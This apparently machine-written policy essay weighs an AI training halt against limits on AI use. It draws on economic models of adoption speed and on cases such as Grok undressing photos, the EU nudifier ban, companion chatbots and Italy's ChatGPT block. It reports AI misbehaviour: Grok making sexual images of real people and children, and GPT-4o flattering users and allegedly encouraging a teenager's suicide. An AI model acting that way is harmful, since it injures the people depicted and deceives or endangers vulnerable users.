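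Suppose two insurers each make $10 million a year with human clerks. If one replaces its clerks with AI and cuts its prices, it makes $14 million and the other makes $4 million. If both do it, competition passes most of the savings on to customers and each makes $9 million. Each insurer makes more by replacing its clerks, whatever the other does, so both replace them and end up with lower profits than they started with. The clerks lose their jobs, though customers benefit from cheaper insurance.

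A training halt would not change either insurer's position, because existing models are enough to start the price war. It could prevent another round, in which a better model let one of them replace its underwriters too. To stop the current round, a rule would have to cover both insurers' use of AI. The dockworkers' contract works somewhat like this. It binds employers at ports from Maine to Texas, so none of their terminals can get ahead by automating fully. The insurers have no such agreement, and making one privately to keep their costs and prices up could break antitrust law.

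## What economic models say about slowing adoption

A rule that kept both insurers from automating would protect their clerks but deny customers cheaper insurance. Several economists have modeled this kind of choice, asking how fast a useful but possibly harmful technology should spread. The models are too simple to forecast anything, but they show which assumptions make slowing down worthwhile.

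### Waiting to learn when harm may be permanent

Much of this work responds to a model by two MIT economists, Acemoglu and Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In the model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one, such as generative AI. The new technology improves faster but may turn out to be a disaster, meaning harms such as disinformation, mass unemployment and AI-aided cyberattacks. If the disaster happens, sectors that use the new technology are damaged, and some of them cannot switch back. For example, schools might discover that chatbots harm learning only after students depend on them.

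Society learns by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. In the main example, the probability that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 8%.

If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, a sector should switch when

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)]

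The left side is this year's gain from switching, where N and O are the sector's output with the new and old technologies. On the right, μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would then arrive, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket adds up a stuck sector's future losses, which are the old output it gives up plus damage of δ times the new output, minus the new output it still produces. These losses grow at the rates g_O and g_N, and society discounts them at the rate ρ.

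In the model, the new technology's advantage over the old one grows and the estimated probability of a disaster falls, so every sector eventually switches to the new technology. Sectors that would lose little in a disaster switch first, and the others wait until a disaster looks unlikely.

### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman compare a new technology that grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one with another that grows 1.8 points faster. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors that have switched cannot go back. Their rule then gives these shares of sectors that should have switched:

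| Years from the start | New technology grows 0.6 points faster | New technology grows 1.8 points faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

The faster technology starts to spread sooner but takes almost 60 years to reach every sector, while the slower one takes a little over 40. A more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong. Its benefits also grow so fast that delaying adoption by a few years forgoes little compared with the later gains.

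The 60-year figure depends heavily on the assumption that society discounts the future at 4% a year, while damage from the faster technology grows at 3.8% a year and never ends. Permanent damage therefore counts as 500 times one year's damage (1/(0.04 − 0.038)), compared with about 71 times for the slower technology. If people could repair the harm within a decade, the case for waiting would be much weaker. If the damage is smaller than what the new technology produces, the result reverses, and faster progress calls for faster adoption.

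In this model, the technology causes damage only in the sectors that use it. This fits harm to students or job applicants better than it fits crime, because a hospital that refuses to buy AI can still be attacked by hackers who use it.

### Why limits may differ by sector

Companies adopt AI too fast in the model because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A uniform tax on AI would delay every sector without changing the order. A separate tax for each sector could correct the order if it equaled the expected damage that companies in that sector ignore.

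Officials rarely know enough to set such taxes. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a rougher policy is still better than doing nothing. It keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen and lets other sectors decide for themselves about adoption. They say this resembles the European Union's AI Act, which has stricter rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and critical infrastructure. They also note that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

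Limiting adoption can leave an important part of the problem unaddressed. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) considers companies whose AI systems expose outsiders to security breaches. Such a company may deploy more AI than is good for society, but restricting deployment alone gives a second-best result because the regulator can't directly control the company's defenses.

### When people can learn only from use

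Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone adopts the technology. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, thinks this is often wrong. For instance, laboratory tests can't show whether students will stop studying once they have AI. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his work in Economic Policy, lists misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as harms that are hard to assess without real use. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) shows that the need to learn from use can be a reason to adopt sooner.

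Suppose a government is deciding whether to let schools use an AI tutor for the next two years. The tutor brings $4 billion in benefits a year, but there is a 30% chance that it also does $10 billion of damage a year. On average, a year of use is worth $1 billion (4 − 0.3 × 10). The government can adopt the tutor everywhere now or wait a year. Any evidence about whether the tutor does damage emerges by the end of the first year.

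| How people find out about the harm | Can schools stop using the tutor? | Value of adopting now | Value of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests outside schools | Yes | $3.8 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Tests outside schools | No | $2.0 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Only from use in schools | Yes | $3.8 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Only from use in schools | No | $2.0 billion | $1.0 billion |

If schools can stop, adopting now brings $1 billion on average in the first year and a 70% chance of $4 billion in the second. If they can't stop, adopting now brings $1 billion on average each year. Waiting brings nothing in the first year. In the second, it brings an average of $2.8 billion if tests have settled the question, or $1 billion if the government still doesn't know the answer.

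Waiting is therefore better only if people can learn about the tutor's effects without using it and schools could not stop using it once they had adopted it. In that case, the government forgoes $1 billion in the first year to avoid a 30% chance of losing $6 billion in the second.

If the chance of harm is instead 50%, a year of use loses $1 billion on average. Adopting now is still worthwhile if schools can stop and use is the only way to learn, because the government accepts that average loss in the first year for an even chance of gaining $4 billion in the second. In the other three cases, it should hold off.

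A small trial is often better than either adopting everywhere or waiting. This example assumes the same 30% risk as before and a trial in a tenth of schools that would reveal the harm as reliably as full adoption. Even if those schools could never stop using the tutor, and use were the only way to learn about the harm, the trial would be worth about $2.7 billion, compared with $2 billion for adopting everywhere and $1 billion for waiting.

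### Trials, approval and liability

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) center their policy on such trials. If a new AI system looks risky enough, the regulator allows only a limited number of people to use it at first. After seeing the results, the regulator either approves a general release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. They cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing as a real example.

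Liability seems simpler, since a developer that must pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to be careful. In this model, liability works perfectly as long as developers and society agree about the risk. Suppose instead that the tutor's developer earns all $4 billion in sales and thinks the chance of harm is 10%, while everyone else thinks it is 50%. The developer expects to pay $1 billion in damages and keep $3 billion, so it releases a product that the public expects to cause a net loss. The regulator could charge optimistic developers a higher tax, but it can't see what they believe, and they would pretend to be pessimists.

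Limits on what a company can be made to pay weaken liability further. If the developer can lose no more than its $4 billion in revenue, it expects to pay only $2 billion even when it agrees that the risk is 50%, so it still releases the tutor.

The policy that economists recommend depends on their assumptions. In an earlier version of their paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither approval nor mandatory testing was enough, but that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome. They still think liability works well when courts can measure the harm and developers know much more than regulators do. The policy they now recommend requires a regulator that can judge the results of a product trial and a product that can be withdrawn, so it can't work for models with published weights.

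### When workers retrain slowly and can't borrow

Automation can be too fast even if it carries no risk of disaster and raises total output. In Beraja and Zorzi's *Inefficient Automation* (2024), workers displaced by machines need time to find or train for another occupation. They expect to earn more later and want to borrow until then, but banks won't lend them enough.

A company deciding when to automate compares money now with money later using the market interest rate. At 4%, it treats $10,000 today as equal to about $11,250 in three years. A claims clerk who has just lost her job and can't borrow might gladly give up $15,000 in three years to have $10,000 now. Slowing automation gives her more income when she needs it most and less later, but the company has no reason to make that trade for her.

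Beraja and Zorzi fitted a more detailed version of the model to American data. The best policy was a tax on automation that started at about 5%, rose to 7% over a decade and was almost gone by year 25. The tax delayed the halfway point of automation from year 16 to year 22. Displaced workers gained the equivalent of 0.8% of their consumption, while other workers lost 0.19% and later generations lost 0.08%. Overall welfare rose by 0.2%, far less than the 4% they reported in a 2022 version of the paper.

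The tax makes sense only because the government in their model can't give displaced workers enough money directly. They estimate that payments worth about $20,000 to the average displaced worker would help those workers as much as the tax does, but would cost far more than the United States budgets for its program for workers who lose jobs to trade. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) also finds that temporary taxes on technology can help when workers adjust slowly.

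Beraja and Zorzi think their argument applies less to AI that works with language, because such AI tends to affect skilled people who can borrow more easily. Lawyers may fit that description, but young people without degrees who can no longer find work in customer service probably don't.

### Why these models cannot rule out a halt

All of these models take the new technology as given. Acemoglu and Lensman fix how fast it improves and ask only when each sector should use it. In the models of Gans and of Guerreiro and colleagues, the AI system already exists. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, companies choose how much to automate with available technology. The models can therefore support slower adoption, but they can't show that slower invention would be worse.

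Economists don't always distinguish pausing AI training from pausing adoption. Gans describes the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter as a call to pause adoption, although it asked for a pause in training. In an opinion piece, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he recommended small experiments "rather than pausing AI development". His model supports the experiments, but it doesn't include AI development, so it can't show whether pausing development would be a mistake.

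Some newer work includes part of what is missing:

- Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, recommend a cap on how fast a technology can grow, which the regulator adjusts as it learns. A single variable stands for both development and deployment, so the model can't say which to slow.
- *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) has separate numbers for how fast AI improves and how fast it spreads. One of its proposals, testing and staged deployment, would slow the spread.
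- *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a company that can deploy AI, try it out or wait while the technology improves outside its control. A halt could take away one reason to wait, so an insurer that was holding out for a better system might install an existing one sooner.
- *GATE* (2025) treats spending on AI research as a choice. It notes that companies capture only a fraction of the benefits of their research, which is a reason for more invention, not less.

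*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) comes closer to a comparison. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models an AI company that divides its computing power among research on more capable models, safety research and customers, and asks who should give some up for safety. Taking it from capability research delays better models, and it also delays the point when that research finishes and frees its chips for customers. Under his main assumptions, the computing power for safety should come entirely from customers if they would get more than about 63.5% of the computing power once capability research was finished. Otherwise, some should come from capability research too.

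But the danger in Gan's model is loss of control, which depends on how capable the AI is and how much safety researchers know, not on how many customers use it. Restricting customers' use therefore makes them worse off and prevents harm only by paying for safety research. The answer could be quite different for harms that use itself causes, such as fraud or lost jobs.

To compare a halt with a limit on adoption, an economic model would have to let society choose how fast to invent as well as how fast to adopt. It would need separate estimates of the harm from existing and future AI systems, because a halt leaves existing systems in use. It would also have to account for what testers can learn before release and whether people use a delay to retrain or repair their defenses.

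Above all, a model comparing a halt with restrictions on deployment would have to allow for people who break the rules. If a government could control every use of AI, it could refuse to allow any new system, so it would never need a halt to prevent harm from use. Suppose a new system has an even chance of being harmful. As with the tutor, its benefits are $4 billion a year, and the damage if it is harmful is $10 billion a year. Testing before release shows whether it is harmful, and the government bans it if so. If a share s of the damage happens anyway, through theft or secret use, the policy is worth 2 − 5s billion dollars a year on average. A perfectly enforced halt is worth zero, so it is the better choice when s is above 40%. The share is probably close to zero for hiring software sold to large employers, but it could be close to one for a tool that criminals can steal and run themselves.

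## Social harms and how limits on use have worked

Governments have already limited some uses of AI, so there is a record of how much harm such limits fail to prevent. The mismatch argument depends on that record, because a restriction on use that prevents almost no harm has little value even if it acts at the right stage.

### Sexual images made with Grok

In late 2025, users of the social network X discovered that Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would undress people in photographs. A user could reply to a stranger's picture with a short request, and Grok would post the altered image. Some of the victims were children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexual images of children, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample.

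An app called DeepNude was already doing much the same to photographs of women in 2019, and people have been able to download capable image generators since 2022. Later models made the pictures more realistic and required less skill. The main difference with Grok was that it worked inside a social network, where the victim's friends and colleagues could see the result. A cap on frontier training would probably not have covered the image generator, and it would not have separated Grok from X.

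xAI's choices seem to have mattered more than Grok's ability. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while an estimated 83.5 million people a month were using it by the end of the year. A lawsuit claims that xAI left out "industry-standard guardrails".

Indonesia restricted access to Grok on January 10, 2026, as Ang (2026) reported in *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk’s Grok AI*, and Malaysia followed a day later. Both governments had internet providers stop looking up the service's address. eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* found that users easily got around the block by changing a setting or using a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a person appear to be in another country.

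Indonesia's and Malaysia's blocks on Grok did little to stop people from using it, but they may have worked better as pressure on X. By January 15, X had announced that Grok would no longer undress real people in photographs, according to Abo Marq (2026), in *Indonesia and Malaysia Ban X’s Grok After Backlash Over Creating Undressed Images*. Both countries restored access after the company promised further safeguards, Indonesia about three weeks after its block. Regulators elsewhere were also threatening X at the time, so nobody can say how much of the change was due to these two countries.

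The change was also incomplete. xAI limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers, which makes abusers easier to identify but doesn't stop them. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation still found such images on the platform.

Europe relied on an existing law, the Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to assess the risks of their services every year and reduce them. Vergnolle found that none of the three assessments X has published mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The European Commission opened a formal investigation in January 2026 but had not reached a decision when Vergnolle wrote in December, even though this was supposed to be an easy case because almost everyone agrees that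 such images of children are illegal.

### The European ban on nudifying tools

The EU then added a ban to its AI Act. Since December 2, 2026, companies may not sell or use AI systems to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

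On the first day of the EU's ban on AI nudifiers, nine of the ten most popular nudifying sites were still open to Europeans. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, adds that nobody can verify the sites' safeguards. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. Of the ten sites, the only one that seemed to be gone was subject to Estonian law.

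One day is too short to judge a ban, but the operators and the governments that were supposed to enforce it had known about it since negotiators agreed on it in May. Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper enforcement framework, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026), and the Belgian parliament had not set a date to vote on its law. Austria had missed the deadline for naming an authority by 16 months. "A ban that nobody enforces is like a speed limit without speed cameras," said Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament who has been a target of deepfakes.

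In *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found that sexual deepfakes depicted or were associated with 50 members, including 46 women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament. For 22 members, the association was a "gateway" page, which puts a nudifying tool next to the person's biography or portrait. Altered sexual images of eight members, all women, were still online.

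Shultz and colleagues blame three features of the earlier European rules: they apply only after the harm, they rely on victims to find and report the images, and they place the strictest duties on the largest platforms, although most of the material is on small sites that are often offshore. They want app stores, payment companies, web hosts and search engines to share responsibility. An anonymous site that can ignore an Austrian regulator still needs a company to process its customers' payments. The Commission has started to move in this direction by asking Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing about nudifying tools.

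A ban this weak could still prevent more harm than a training halt. Suppose it stops a tenth of harmful use, roughly what would happen if one of ten equally popular sites closed and its users went nowhere else. By the earlier comparison, a halt would prevent more harm only if the next generation of models made each use at least 11% more harmful (1/0.9 is about 1.11). The increase may be smaller than that, because existing image generators already do what abusers want.

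### Companion chatbots and GPT-4o

People use *companion chatbots* for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some users come to depend on them and withdraw from other people. In a few cases, a chatbot has gone along with a user's delusions or suicidal thoughts.

This harm doesn't require a frontier model either. The companion app Replika dates from 2017. The chatbot in the suicide case that the Future of Life Institute cited in 2023 was based on GPT-J, a small open-weight model from 2021. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and his mother sued the company.

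OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, exposed many more people to the problem. OpenAI didn't market it as a companion, but many people found it warm and became attached to it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update within days because it had made the model too flattering. The company said it had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened other training that kept flattery in check. In August the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged their son's suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility.

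In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With about 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. Attachment is not always harmful, and OpenAI used its own definition, so the number is only a rough guide to the size of the problem.

Later models seem to have reduced the harm. OpenAI said GPT-5, released in August 2025, gave sycophantic answers to under 6% of the prompts in a test designed to elicit them, down from 14.5%. Clinicians who compared GPT-4o with the version of GPT-5 updated in October found 42% fewer undesirable answers from the newer model in conversations about emotional reliance. However, OpenAI was testing its own product, and tests of a model's answers can't show whether lonely people were better off a year later.

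When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the launch of GPT-5, some users protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. A halt that froze every model in the spring of 2025 would have satisfied these users, but it would also have left everyone else with the more flattering model. A halt on pretraining alone would have allowed both the bad update and its repair, since both were done in post-training.

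New generations of models do not always help. A model that remembers years of conversation and speaks in a convincing voice could be harder to stop using than GPT-4o was, and a company that earns money from users' attention has a reason to build one. OpenAI chose to make GPT-5 less flattering under pressure from lawsuits and bad publicity.

New York's law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York requires regular reminders that the companion is not human. California requires a reminder at least every three hours for users the operator knows to be minors. It also requires measures against sexual content for those users and lets injured users sue. On the day he signed California's law, Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion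 chatbots away from children.

The suicide procedures could save lives, since the words a company needs to respond to appear in the conversation itself. The reminders are less likely to reduce dependence, because most people who love a chatbot already know it is software. Nobody has good evidence yet on the effect of either law. California's operators don't have to send the state annual reports until July 2027, and these will include the number of referrals to crisis services, not cases of dependence. Character.AI made the most drastic restriction so far in November 2025, when it stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 after lawsuits and questions from regulators.

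### Italy's block of ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority restricted a whole product at once when it blocked ChatGPT on April 1, 2023, four months after the service launched and less than three weeks after GPT-4 came out. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. Unlike most of the harms in this debate, this one arises partly in training, and later models that learn from more personal data could make it worse. A training halt would at least have stopped OpenAI from collecting data for its next model.

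The block is useful evidence because two economists at Monash University measured its effects. Their first paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), is known for its finding that Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days. That figure refers only to the chance that a programmer published a new version of some software on GitHub. The chance was 2.4% on an average day, and it fell by 1.2 percentage points. The drop occurred only among programmers who listed an organization on their profile, and broader measures of output showed no clear change.

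Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper a year later with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which does not include the large drop. They compared more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the block and four after. Overall, the block had no significant effect on the quantity or quality of Italians' output, although they resolved fewer reported problems in their software.

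Less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT. In the first two business days of the block, they were about 10% more likely to produce anything, and other programmers accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. One possible reason is that ChatGPT was often wrong in 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a study in which 52% of its answers to programming questions contained errors, and beginners would have had the most trouble spotting them. Much better models have come out since, so a similar block today could have the opposite effect.

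Many Italians looked for a way around the block. On the first working day, VPNs' share of Italian Google searches was 52 points higher than Kreitmeir and Raschky would otherwise have expected, on a scale where 100 is the busiest day of the period. Over the week, the number of people using hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals users' locations, rose by about 9%, while use of ordinary Tor connections hardly changed. Bocconi University mentions reports of a 400% increase in VPN downloads. These figures don't show how many people regained access to ChatGPT, but they suggest that a determined user could. People who didn't try to get around the block could still legally use Claude, Google's Bard or GitHub's coding assistant.

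The authority lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. OpenAI gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data and asked Italian users to confirm their age. As with Grok, the block changed the company's behavior more than it changed what people could do, and it would have delayed a scammer in Italy only briefly.

### Automated decisions and Article 5

Officials and companies used software to judge people long before chatbots existed. In 2013 the Dutch tax authority began scoring applications for childcare benefits with a model that considered whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The model was one cause of a scandal in which officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The scandal brought down the government in 2021. Newer models could extend automated judgment to letters, interviews and video, but halting their development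 would not have prevented the harm to the Dutch parents, because a system like the tax authority's needs only a few columns of data and some statistics.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some of these uses. The original list includes social scoring, some software that predicts who will commit a crime, emotion detection in schools and workplaces, and databases of faces collected from the internet, as Andrews summarizes in *First EU AI Act provisions now in effect*. The ban on nudifying tools is a later addition.

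These bans began to apply on February 2, 2025, but the rules for enforcing them didn't apply until 18 months later, on August 2, 2026. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) noted that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states. In May, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) reviewed the list of bans and found little practical experience to judge them by. Most governments at the Commission's meeting on the subject saw no need for changes.

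Some companies probably obeyed whether or not anyone was enforcing the law. A bank with a compliance department, for example, is unlikely to install emotion-detecting cameras once they are illegal. Clearview AI, an American company that collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet, is a harder case. Privacy authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands had already fined it more than €90 million in total under older laws. Clearview responded to the Dutch fine by saying it had no place of business in the EU and that the law didn't apply to it.

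During the Commission's review, one member state suggested banning AI systems intended for developing malware. The Commission thought other European laws covered the danger sufficiently and left the issue for further monitoring.

More common decisions, such as which job applicants to interview, fall under a separate set of rules for high-risk systems. These were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Laws against discrimination still apply, but a rejected applicant rarely knows that a program ranked her, so she may not realize she has a case.

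### What made some restrictions work

xAI and OpenAI changed their products within weeks because governments knew whom to pressure and the companies wanted to stay in those markets. The nudifying sites have less to lose, and Clearview shows that knowing a company's name is not enough if it has no office or customers that a regulator can reach. In such cases, governments may do better to act against a business that the offender depends on, as Shultz and colleagues suggest.

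Someone also has to notice the harm. Grok posted its images in public, where campaigners and journalists could count them within days. A dockworker can see an automated crane and report it to the union. But a teenager's conversations with a chatbot they depend on are private, as are most hiring decisions and a chatbot's attempts to influence a voter. Regulators need the company's records to find these harms, so it matters that X could leave Grok out of three reports without anyone stopping it.

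Open weights make both problems worse. Shultz and colleagues want the European ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models, and such a rule could apply to a website that sells access to one. It would do very little to stop a student from downloading an image generator and using it on photographs of his classmates. The school or the police can still punish him if he shares the pictures, but by then his classmates have already suffered most of the harm.

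A fine of 7% of turnover won't deter companies if there is no official to impose it. Many of the failures in Europe have been administrative, such as an authority not yet designated or a law waiting for a vote. These failures are good evidence that governments may not carry out use restrictions. But hiring 50 investigators would cost far less than giving up a generation of useful models, so it makes little sense to treat the failures as proof that such restrictions can't work. Vergnolle similarly asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or should vigorously enforce the ones it has.

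### Whether rules arrive too late

Supporters of a halt can reply that all these restrictions came after people had been hurt. The dates mostly bear them out.

| Harm | Early public warning | Restriction | Delay | Did it need a new law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's sexual images | Late December 2025 | Indonesia's block, January 2026 | About two weeks | No |
| ChatGPT's use of personal data | November 2022, at its release | Italy's block, April 2023 | Four months | No |
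| Dependence on companion chatbots | March 2023, report of a suicide | New York's law, November 2025 | Over two and a half years | Yes |
| Nudifying apps | June 2019, DeepNude | EU ban, December 2026 | Seven and a half years | Yes |
| Biased hiring software | October 2018, news of a tool that Amazon had scrapped | EU high-risk rules, December 2027 | Nine years | Yes |

What counts as the first warning is debatable in each row, but no reasonable choice would shorten a delay from years to weeks. Restrictions came quickly where an official already had the power to impose them, and slowly where a legislature had to create that power. The 2023 pause letter called for watermarking, but the EU's requirement that AI systems mark their output in a machine-readable way didn't begin to apply until August 2026, with older systems exempt until December.

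Models changed a lot during such delays. New York's law took effect three months after OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's standard model. Between the Grok scandal and the EU's ban on nudifying tools, OpenAI went from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. The delay matters less for the EU's ban because it is defined by the forbidden result and so also covers new image generators.

A halt would also need a law or a treaty, however, and there is no reason to expect a legislature that took years to act on companion chatbots to pass one faster. A halt would probably have come too late to prevent most of these harms. DeepNude, biased hiring software, ChatGPT and companion apps already existed when the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in March 2023. If governments had imposed that pause and never lifted it, it might have prevented GPT-4o, provided officials judged that model more powerful than GPT-4.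 It might also have kept xAI, which was just starting, from building a popular chatbot, though not from adding an image generator to X.

This comparison somewhat understates the case for a halt, because a record of past harms can't include harms that require a model nobody has built. The delays in the table are alarming for harms of that kind. If a new model gave criminals a dangerous ability and governments took two years to pass a law against using it, anyone could probably download an equivalent open-weight model long before the law took effect.

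Officials would need to already have the power to act when such a model appeared. The US government had such a power when it made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, though that power would not have worked on downloaded copies.
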